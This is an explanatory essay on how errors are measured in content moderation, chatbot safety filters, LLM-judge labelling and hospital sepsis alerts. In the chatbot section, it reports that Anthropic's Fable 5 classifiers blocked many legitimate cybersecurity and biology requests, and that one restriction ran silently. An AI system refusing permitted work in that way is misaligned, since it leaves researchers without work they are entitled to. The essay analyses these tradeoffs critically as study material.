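In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that someone always chooses whose views count, if only by recruiting the raters, and that this choice should be explicit. Their system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The user specifies the jury's makeup, for instance six women and six men. The system then draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's verdict and combines the verdicts. When 18 moderators of online communities composed juries, these had 2.9 times as many non-white members as juries reflecting the dataset's raters would have had, and using them altered 14% of the classifications.

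Targeted groups may recognise abuse that others miss, which is a reason to give them more seats on the jury. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that people's own experience of harassment affects how they rate comments. But whoever picks the jury can pick the result, and two sensible people could pick different juries. The jurors are also simulated, and the simulations will be least reliable for groups with few raters in the data. Recruiting more raters from those groups would help, but Muhumuza and colleagues warn that it exposes people to slurs and threats against their own community. They call for fair pay, content warnings and mental health support.

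A platform's written policy seems the best reference label for measuring whether moderators follow its rules, because the platform says it removes posts that break them. Labels based on the policy can't show whether the rules are right. Reporting how a varied group of raters divides on the same posts would give some idea of how many users would reject the decisions.

### What platforms disclose about their errors

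Meta said in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It repeated the estimate in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) and reported that it had since halved its mistakes in the United States. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave worldwide figures for the first time, reporting that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct.

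Meta also expresses this as fewer than one mistaken removal per 1,000 pieces of content. That sounds better mainly because the rate is out of all content, and Meta removes less than 1% of what people post. With 200 billion posts in a quarter, one in 1,000 would be 200 million mistaken removals.

The precision figures combine all kinds of prohibited content, so they don't show how often Meta is right about hate speech, where disputes are probably more common than for nudity or spam. A platform can also raise its precision without getting better at detection. Since January 2025, Meta has relied more on user reports before acting on less severe violations. That should avoid some wrongful removals, but it could leave more prohibited posts up.

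Meta checks for this second kind of error by measuring prevalence, the share of sampled content that reviewers find to be prohibited. It reported that prevalence had stayed level in most areas. Measured bullying and harassment rose on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed largely to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. If Meta is right, the rise mostly reflects a change in the reference labels rather than in the content.

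The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges online platforms to report on their moderation at least once a year. According to the European Commission, the reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, object that the law doesn't define "accuracy" or specify the test data or the reference labels. Accuracy in the literal sense, the share of decisions that are correct, is nearly useless for a category as rare as hate speech. The Commission says a common template now makes it easy to compare the number of decisions across platforms, but accuracy figures will be comparable only if the platforms also choose their samples and labels in the same way.

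Platforms already count appeals, and these counts may work as a warning sign of wrongful removals, but they give a poor estimate of the error rate. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses Meta's figures to examine whether a jump in enforcement meant that the company was removing more innocent posts, on the reasoning that more wrongful removals should lead to more appeals.

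Reversals on appeal are a poor measure of how often a platform wrongly removes posts. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. Users appeal 30 of the wrongful removals and 34 of the other 850, and reviewers reverse 24 of the former and two of the latter. The platform has then reversed 2.6% of its removals and 41% of the appealed ones, while the true error rate is 15%. A simpler appeal form could double the number of reversals even if the number of mistakes stayed the same. This is a case of selective labels, because reviewers only check the removals that users choose to appeal. Reviewers also usually apply the same policy as the first moderator, so reversals can't be used to tell whether the policy itself is too broad.

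Appeals against removals provide no information about hateful posts that a platform leaves up. When Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues checked the tweets in their sample five months later, 80% of the hateful ones were still online. The rest may have disappeared for reasons other than being hateful, since hateful tweets were only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to be gone than comparable neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. For scams, the difference was 29 points. The researchers attribute the gap more to staffing than to technology. They estimate that if moderators reviewed the highest-ranked English tweets, this could prevent 80% of users' exposure to hate in English, at a cost of about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

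## Filters for harmful requests to chatbots

A social media platform usually judges a post after someone has published it, but an AI company has to judge a request before its chatbot answers. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against requests that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of approved organisations, had some of these lifted. The latest versions keep this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

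Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If one flags a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. First, a probe uses the model's internal activations to pick out traffic that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and the decision to block depends on both results.

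Two stages together can have a much lower false positive rate than either alone. Suppose the probe sends 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones to the second model, which flags 95% of the harmful requests it sees and 2% of the harmless ones. Together they catch 94% of harmful requests and block 0.1% of harmless ones, and the second model reads only about 5% of the traffic.

The filter needs a definition of "harmful", and many security tasks are dual-use, meaning that they help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic trained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories:

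| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow |

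Some blocks on harmless requests are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. After US export controls forced it to suspend the model, it brought Fable 5 back in July with a stricter classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

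"False positive" can therefore mean two things. If a company hires someone to test its defences and Fable 5 refuses to write the attack code, the filter has followed its policy but blocked a legitimate user. An evaluator would count this as a correct block when scoring against the policy, but as a false positive when scoring against the user's purpose.

### Judging the user as well as the text

An attacker and a hired tester may send the same request. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference is who is doing the work and whether they have authorisation. Harmful and legitimate requests are also hard to tell apart in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. Researchers isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood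 pressure.

Suppose 10,000 members of the public send a chatbot the same request for attack code, and 500 of them intend to use it illegally. A classifier that reads only the text must treat them all alike. Its sensitivity and false positive rate on these requests are equal, so a flag does not change the odds of harm. Blocking everyone stops 500 attackers and turns away 9,500 legitimate users. If 10,000 identical requests came from vetted security teams, perhaps five would be from a dishonest employee or a stolen account. The base rate is then 0.05% instead of 5%, so allowing the request may be reasonable.

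Anthropic uses this difference when it approves users for Mythos. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, which also cover some of its other models. Defense Access is for work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real, and individuals can apply with a government photo ID. Red Team Access is for authorised break-in tests and writing exploits. Only organisations can apply for it, and they must show evidence such as staff certifications or past test reports. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

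Vetting users is also a form of classification, and it produces its own errors. An independent researcher who lawfully writes exploits can't get Red Team Access, however good their record, because only organisations are eligible. A certified firm may employ someone who misuses the model. The text of a request still matters after approval, since every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic also warns approved users that the filters may still block work their tier allows.

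Even without vetting, the text of a request gives a filter some evidence of who is asking. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, the form in which users usually receive it. Anthropic reasons that searching compiled programs is more often an attacker's technique, because defenders tend to have the source code. The form of the code is only a proxy for who is asking, and it fails in both directions. An attacker can download open-source code, and a hospital may need to check a program whose supplier keeps the source code secret.

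### Why most blocked requests can be legitimate

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95 of them. The share of blocks that are mistaken depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 95 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 91% |
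| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 51% |

The filter in the first row would have a precision of 99.5% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The share of harmful requests in live traffic may be higher or lower than one in 10,000, but it would have to be about one in 190 for half of this filter's blocks to be correct.

A block is therefore weak evidence against a user. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* likewise states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

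### Published rates on test prompts and live traffic

Anthropic's results on curated prompts mostly concern harmful requests. According to the June announcement, an outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits or evading defences. The system card says that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a test of how many harmful examples they flag. A filter that blocked everything would do equally well on both tests. The card also says that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but that test measured the model's own refusals, not how often the separate classifiers block such requests.

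Anthropic said at launch that, in live traffic, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This figure includes correct blocks and counts sessions instead of requests, so it isn't a false positive rate. If every session had 20 requests and each request independently had the same chance of triggering a fallback, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. Fallbacks probably cluster in some sessions, so the actual share of requests may differ.

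The average also doesn't show which users are most affected. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a virologist could have hit a fallback in nearly every working session while most programmers never saw one. This would barely change the overall rate, just as failures in Northern Ireland barely changed the HMRC pilot's overall success rate.

In August Anthropic announced that a new classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. If so, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were on requests that the company now allows, so the old filter's precision in biology was at most 15% under the current policy. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the same 85% as a cut in fallbacks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. We can't infer the old filter's precision from a cut in that group alone, because the group excludes the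 research queries that the new classifier still blocks.

The announcement of Fable 5.1 also describes a 60% improvement in cybersecurity in two ways, first as 60% fewer false positives and later as around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These measures can differ. Suppose the old filter blocked 40 ordinary coding requests, 30 searches for flaws in source code and 30 requests for exploits, while the new one blocks 10 ordinary coding requests, no searches and 30 requests for exploits. Interventions have fallen by 60%, from 100 to 40. False positives have fallen by 75% under the old policy, which prohibited the searches, and by 86% under the new one, which allows them. Anthropic says that part of its improvement came from allowing searches for flaws.

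On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter filters, scored 55.8%. The gap is a rough measure of how much the filters reduce performance. Some of it could be chance, and some could come from security tasks that Anthropic intended to block, which went to a weaker model.

### Complaints from researchers

Security researchers complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, said that even asking the model to write secure code triggered the safeguards. Silicon Canals objected that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain what a prion is without switching to a weaker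 one. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch."

Anthropic did not dispute that the filters blocked harmless work, but replied that it was reducing false positives in biology and that approved biologists would be able to use Mythos. In August it added that it had blocked biology broadly on purpose, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. That update allowed everyday health and educational questions again, but Anthropic said that Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research or drug development.

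Whether this tradeoff was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the first row of the table above, the filter blocks about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one. That is worthwhile if a harmful answer would do more than 53 times as much damage as a needless fallback. For help with a biological weapon it clearly would, especially as the user still gets an answer from another capable model. The case for blocking is much weaker when the request is to find a software flaw that other widely available tools can find, because an attacker could use one of those instead. Anthropic's own categories reflect this difference, but its safety margin still blocked many such requests.

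Users can complain only about restrictions they notice, so their complaints cannot help to count the false positives of a silent one. Silicon Canals also criticised a silent restriction on people developing advanced language models. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said it had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. It called this the wrong tradeoff and apologised.

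### When another model supplies the labels

To measure a false positive rate on live traffic, someone has to determine which requests were harmless. Reading enough requests by hand is slow and intrusive, so developers often use a language model to label them. For the 5.1 system card, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two other Claude models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to label which sessions were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 did.

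This is more realistic than a set of invented prompts, but people may ask Opus different things from what they ask Fable. The judge may also share the filter's mistakes, as Lavender's checkers may have done, and any session that both misread as an attack would be missing from the "defensive" sample. The source of labels can greatly affect measured performance. In *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, Vasquez (2026) found that models sorting scientific records by subject had F1 scores of about 0.54 against labels from the usual process, but about 0.03 against independently verified ones.

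If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can correct the share of requests it calls harmful. That share has two parts, the harmful requests it catches and the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

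If a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate labels 6% of requests harmful, the true share of harmful requests is (6 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or about 1.2%. Only about 18% of the requests it labels harmful really are.

The correction is fragile because it subtracts two numbers of similar size:

| Judge's assumed sensitivity | Judge's assumed false positive rate | Implied share of harmful requests |
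|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 4% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 6% | 0% |
| 90% | 7% | −1.2% |

A ten-point error in the judge's sensitivity barely changes the estimated share of harmful requests, but a one-point error in its false positive rate can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. Suppose the judge flagged 25 of 500 harmless requests that people checked. The estimated false positive rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so the share of harmful requests could be anything from zero to 3.3%. Reducing the margin to a quarter of a point would take about 29,000 harmless requests. The estimate is also valid only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on live traffic as on the checked sample, which is doubtful if the sample contains easier cases.

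### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood as a way to get more from a small number of human labels. The method uses a small set of cases that both people and the judge have labelled and a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. It finds the true share, sensitivity and false positive rate that together make all the observed labels most probable.

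The constraint keeps the judge's two error rates within ranges calculated from the human-labelled cases. By default these are 75% credible intervals, which have a 75% probability of containing the true rate if every rate was equally likely beforehand. If the judge had flagged five of 100 harmless cases, its false positive rate would have to lie between about 3% and 8%. More human labels narrow the range. Without such limits, a method with few labels can produce an implausible error rate because it fits the data slightly better.

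Shen and colleagues tested the method on real data by estimating how often a small language model misclassified toxic comments. They also estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, with a larger model as the judge. The method reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth) by up to about 9% compared with existing ways of combining human and model labels. A second version, which groups cases by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates for each group, reduced it by up to about 23% on the toxic comments and by over 30% on the unsafe answers.

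The gains were modest, and were largest when human labels were scarce. A 9% cut in squared error makes the typical error about 5% smaller, and a 30% cut makes it about 16% smaller. The limits can also introduce bias if they exclude the judge's true rates. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, an error in the false positive rate biases the estimate far more than an equal error in sensitivity does. By their formula, the bias is about 84 times as large when the true share is 1.2%.

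### More than one defensible answer

The correction and the newer method both assume the human labels are right. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines rating tasks in which one person may find several answers defensible. Unlike the disagreement between raters described for hate speech, this doubt is within a single rater, and having to choose one answer hides it. People and models may resolve the doubt differently, so a judge model can appear wrong for giving an answer the rater would also have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, and find that forced choices can lead evaluators to pick a considerably worse judge.

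Suppose people review 1,000 requests and find 10 clearly harmful, 960 clearly harmless and 30 that they could defend labelling either way. A judge flags the 10, all of the 30 and 20 of the harmless ones, or 6% of the total. If the 30 count as harmless, the judge's false positive rate is 5.1% and the Rogan and Gladen correction gives a true share of 1%. If they count as harmful, the false positive rate is 2.1% and the correction gives 4%. Checking more requests would make each figure more precise but would not bring them closer together.

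## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and it contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that warns of it. A hospital usually finds out what happened to a patient after an alert, whereas an AI company rarely learns what a user would have done with a blocked answer. Sepsis is still a difficult category to score, because it has several definitions and, as *Sepsis in silico* notes, no single definitive test.

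### Competing definitions

Researchers usually find sepsis cases by applying a rule to electronic records. The Sepsis-3 rule, common in clinical research, requires a culture (a laboratory test for microbes), antibiotics and worsening organ function. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, generally requires a culture, organ dysfunction and at least four days of antibiotics. SEP-1, the basis of a Medicare measure of hospital quality, requires a suspected infection, two signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction, all within six hours of each other.

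Billing codes are easier to search but miss many patients. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* found sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients by reviewing medical records, but in only 1.0% or 1.4% by billing codes, depending on the codes used. Even if every coded patient had sepsis, the codes missed about two-thirds of cases. Hospitals also have financial reasons to code illnesses as more severe, according to *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, so the recorded rate can rise even when the true rate doesn't.

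The clinical rules disagree with each other too. In *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance of deep-learning-based sepsis*, only 52% of the patients who met Sepsis-3 also met the CDC's definition. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored one model against three definitions on the same 198,494 hospital visits. The last row of this table is calculated from their figures:

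| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Precision at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Factor by which an alert multiplied the odds of sepsis | 4.3 | 6.0 | 3.1 |

The model was best at picking out SEP-1 cases, but its precision was highest for Sepsis-3 because Sepsis-3 cases were more than twice as common. If SEP-1 cases had been as common as Sepsis-3 cases, precision for SEP-1 would have been over 15%.

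Sepsis-3 and the CDC's definition both depend on what doctors did. If nobody recognises a patient's sepsis and orders a culture and antibiotics, the patient counts as a non-case, and an alert that caught the illness counts as a false alarm. A wrong alert can also count as correct if it prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason.

A warning may also be most useful before the official time of onset. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. In Dutta and colleagues' test, the median warning came 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 onset.

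### The 2021 test of Epic's model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model regularly scores each patient from 0 to 100. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. According to a summary by the US health research institute NHLBI, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these, a sensitivity of 33%, although it raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Its precision was 12% and its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

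Much of the gap seems to come from the labels. Epic identified sepsis cases by billing codes and set the onset at when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to the CDC's and Medicare's. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

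Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients. Ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one, and each hospital has to tune the model before use. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients in real use whom staff might otherwise have missed.

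The first part of this reply is weak. The threshold was a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds it already did. Changing the threshold would not have affected the AUROC, which covers every threshold. The point about the 183 patients is stronger, since an alert helps most when staff have not noticed the illness. But these patients were only 7% of those with sepsis, and the model raised about 38 alerts in total for every one of them.

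### Alerts that follow the doctor's suspicion

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the same version on 77,582 stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They varied which of the model's scores counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
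| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, precision is about the same as the base rate, so alerts on randomly chosen patients would have been right as often. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor was already treating the patient, which researchers call label leakage. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

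Leakage doesn't explain the whole fall. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they counted only its scores from before treatment. Less information is available early in a stay, so even a model that doesn't use doctors' orders does worse.

### Tests of the second version

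Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original regression formula with an ensemble of decision trees, used Sepsis-3 as its label, and let hospitals retrain the model on their own records. Its inputs still include medication records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. At each one they chose the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

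| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site. It also seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicion. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC for Sepsis-3 when they cut off the scores at the first culture or intravenous antibiotic, but a drop from 0.89 to 0.75 when the cutoff was the first lactate test.

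Base rates alone don't explain the differences in precision. MetroHealth had the lowest base rate, but precision was lower at Michigan, where sepsis was more than twice as common. Michigan and Oregon are referral centres with more complex patients, whose sepsis is probably harder to distinguish from their other illnesses. Thresholds also don't transfer between hospitals. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

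The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. Treating them as misses would lower sensitivity there to 42%.

Performance also depends on whether an evaluator counts patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a version of the model without local retraining, on 31,951 stays in the Boston area. Counting each stay once, by its highest relevant score, gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%. Checking at each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, gave an AUROC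 of 0.62 and a precision of 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

Muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert, a common remedy for too many alarms, lowered the AUROC to 0.53. An early false alarm can silence a later alert that would have been correct. Wong and colleagues found a higher AUROC, 0.75 to 0.86, for individual scores predicting sepsis over the next four hours, perhaps because their hospitals had retrained the model.

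### Choosing a threshold by the cost of errors

Whether a precision of 12% is acceptable depends on how a hospital values a caught case against a false alarm. Net benefit puts both on one scale:

net benefit = true positives per patient − false positives per patient × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of sepsis at which staff would want to act. Staff who would act at 10% accept nine unnecessary checks to catch one case, so they count each false alarm as one ninth as important as a caught case. p is not one of Epic's scores, since a score of 10 doesn't mean a 10% chance of sepsis.

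The rounded rates from the 2021 test give roughly 23 true and 157 false alerts per 1,000 stays. At a threshold of 10%, net benefit is 23 − 157 ÷ 9, or about 5.6 per 1,000, equivalent to catching five or six cases with no false alarms. At 15%, the odds are 3 to 17 and net benefit is about −4.7, so the ward would do better to switch the alerts off. Net benefit is zero when the threshold equals the precision, about 13% on these figures.

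A positive net benefit shows only that following the alerts is better than checking no one, but a ward could also check everyone. In this example, the 820 stays without an alert include 47 with sepsis, or 5.7%. A ward that would act at a 5% chance of sepsis should therefore check those patients too. At that threshold, checking everyone has a net benefit of 21 per 1,000, compared with about 15 for following the alerts. The original model was useful only to wards with a threshold between about 6% and 13%.

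Two wards can reasonably choose thresholds on different sides of those limits. If an alert only sends a nurse to the bedside for a few minutes, staff may accept 19 unnecessary checks for each case, which is a threshold of 5%. If it leads straight to strong antibiotics, they may accept only four unnecessary treatments, a threshold of 20%. The wards can agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether to use the model, because they weigh missed cases against unnecessary alerts differently.

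The calculation also treats every true alert as equally valuable, although many are for patients doctors are already treating. If only the 183 patients in Epic's reply count as true positives, the break-even threshold drops to about 2.6%.

At a threshold of 15%, the second version's net benefit is positive at Oregon, Emory and MetroHealth but still negative at Michigan. Dutta and colleagues found a benefit only at low thresholds, where a false alarm does little harm.

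### Averaging over plausible base rates

A developer that sells a model to hundreds of hospitals can't expect test results from a single base rate to hold at all of them. Flores and colleagues propose averaging net benefit over the range from the lowest to the highest plausible base rate. They fix the harm of a missed case relative to a false alarm, apply the prior-odds correction to the scores at each base rate, and flag patients whose corrected probability exceeds the threshold. They space the base rates evenly on a log-odds scale, so in a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about half the weight falls below one in 1,000.

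Suppose an alert has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 12%, and hospitals' base rates run from 2% to 7%. The net benefit per 1,000 patients is:

| Threshold probability | Base rate 2% | Base rate 4% | Base rate 7% | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.8 | 17.9 | 36.1 | 18.0 |
| 10% | −1.1 | 11.2 | 29.6 | 11.3 |
| 15% | −8.8 | 3.7 | 22.3 | 3.7 |

The table keeps the alert the same at every base rate. Under the full proposal, the −1.1 would become zero. At a base rate of 2%, a flagged patient has only a 9% chance of sepsis, so a ward with a 10% threshold would stop acting on the flags. (Flores and colleagues use a version of net benefit that rewards correctly unflagged patients instead of charging for false alarms. At a given base rate and cost, this adds the same amount to every model's result, so it doesn't change which model is best.)

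Each row uses one cost ratio, so a hospital that is unsure of its costs can compare several rows. One could also average over a range of costs, but Flores and colleagues find the resulting formulas opaque and slow to compute, and leave a practical version to future work.

Accuracy reflects a single base rate and a single ratio of the harm from a missed case to the harm from a false alarm. Flores and colleagues prove that, for calibrated scores, AUROC is proportional to an average of accuracy over many base rates. The model's scores determine how much weight each base rate gets, so two models' accuracy may be averaged over different ranges, neither chosen by the hospital. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. In a small set of intensive-care records, a score for predicting death had a higher AUROC for African American patients than for white patients, but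 its probabilities were badly off for African American patients and nearly right for white patients.

Averaging over base rates is most useful for choosing between models before anyone knows where they will run. A hospital that knows its base rate is 2% should look at the 2% column, where the alert does harm at a threshold of 10% even though its average is good. Averaging also assumes label shift, under which the false positive rate is the same at every hospital. That rate varied from 4% to 17% across Wong and colleagues' four sites, so averaging can't replace testing in several hospitals.

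### Records, silent tests and trials

Epic's model is proprietary, but researchers could test it without the company's help because hospitals keep the scores, the doctors' orders and the outcomes. Nobody outside the Israeli army can do the same for Lavender. Doctors at hospitals can also reread a patient's whole record after discharge, including test results that were not available when the alert fired, so it is possible to measure errors in the labels. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* reports that the CDC's definition has 70% sensitivity and 70% precision.

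Hospitals can also run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff, so that alerts can't influence the treatment that later determines the label. Dutta and colleagues did this, as did Tuttle and colleagues. Wong and colleagues tested a model already in use, so they could not rule out such influence, although sepsis rates had stayed close to their earlier levels.

None of these tests shows whether alerts help patients. When Kamran and colleagues published their results, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had reported benefits in clinical use (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Dutta and colleagues know of only one study of the model that suggests better outcomes. It found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began, but it compared two periods and identified patients by billing codes.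 Staff who look harder for sepsis will record milder cases. If 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die one year, and the next year is the same except that the hospital also codes 50 patients with milder cases, two of whom die, the death rate falls from 20% to under 15% without anyone being saved.

Medicine usually tests interventions with randomised trials, and researchers have run some on sepsis warning systems. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, finds that AI tools improve care processes, such as the time to antibiotics, more consistently than they improve survival. Dutta and colleagues call for further study of the clinical impact of Epic's second version, and Wong and colleagues call for research on whether it reduces deaths. A trial could show the alerts for a random half of patients, keep them silent for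 the rest, and compare deaths among all patients in each half, so the result would not depend on any definition of sepsis.

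## What the law counts as a reasonable mistake

A wrong sepsis alert usually wastes a few minutes of a nurse's time. When a wrong flag leads to an air strike or an arrest, a court or an inquiry may have to decide whether the mistake was excusable. The law of armed conflict and American constitutional law both excuse some mistakes if the person who made them acted reasonably on the available evidence, but neither sets an acceptable error rate.

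### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the duty to verify is also binding under customary international law, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of a 2026 American strike on an Iranian school.

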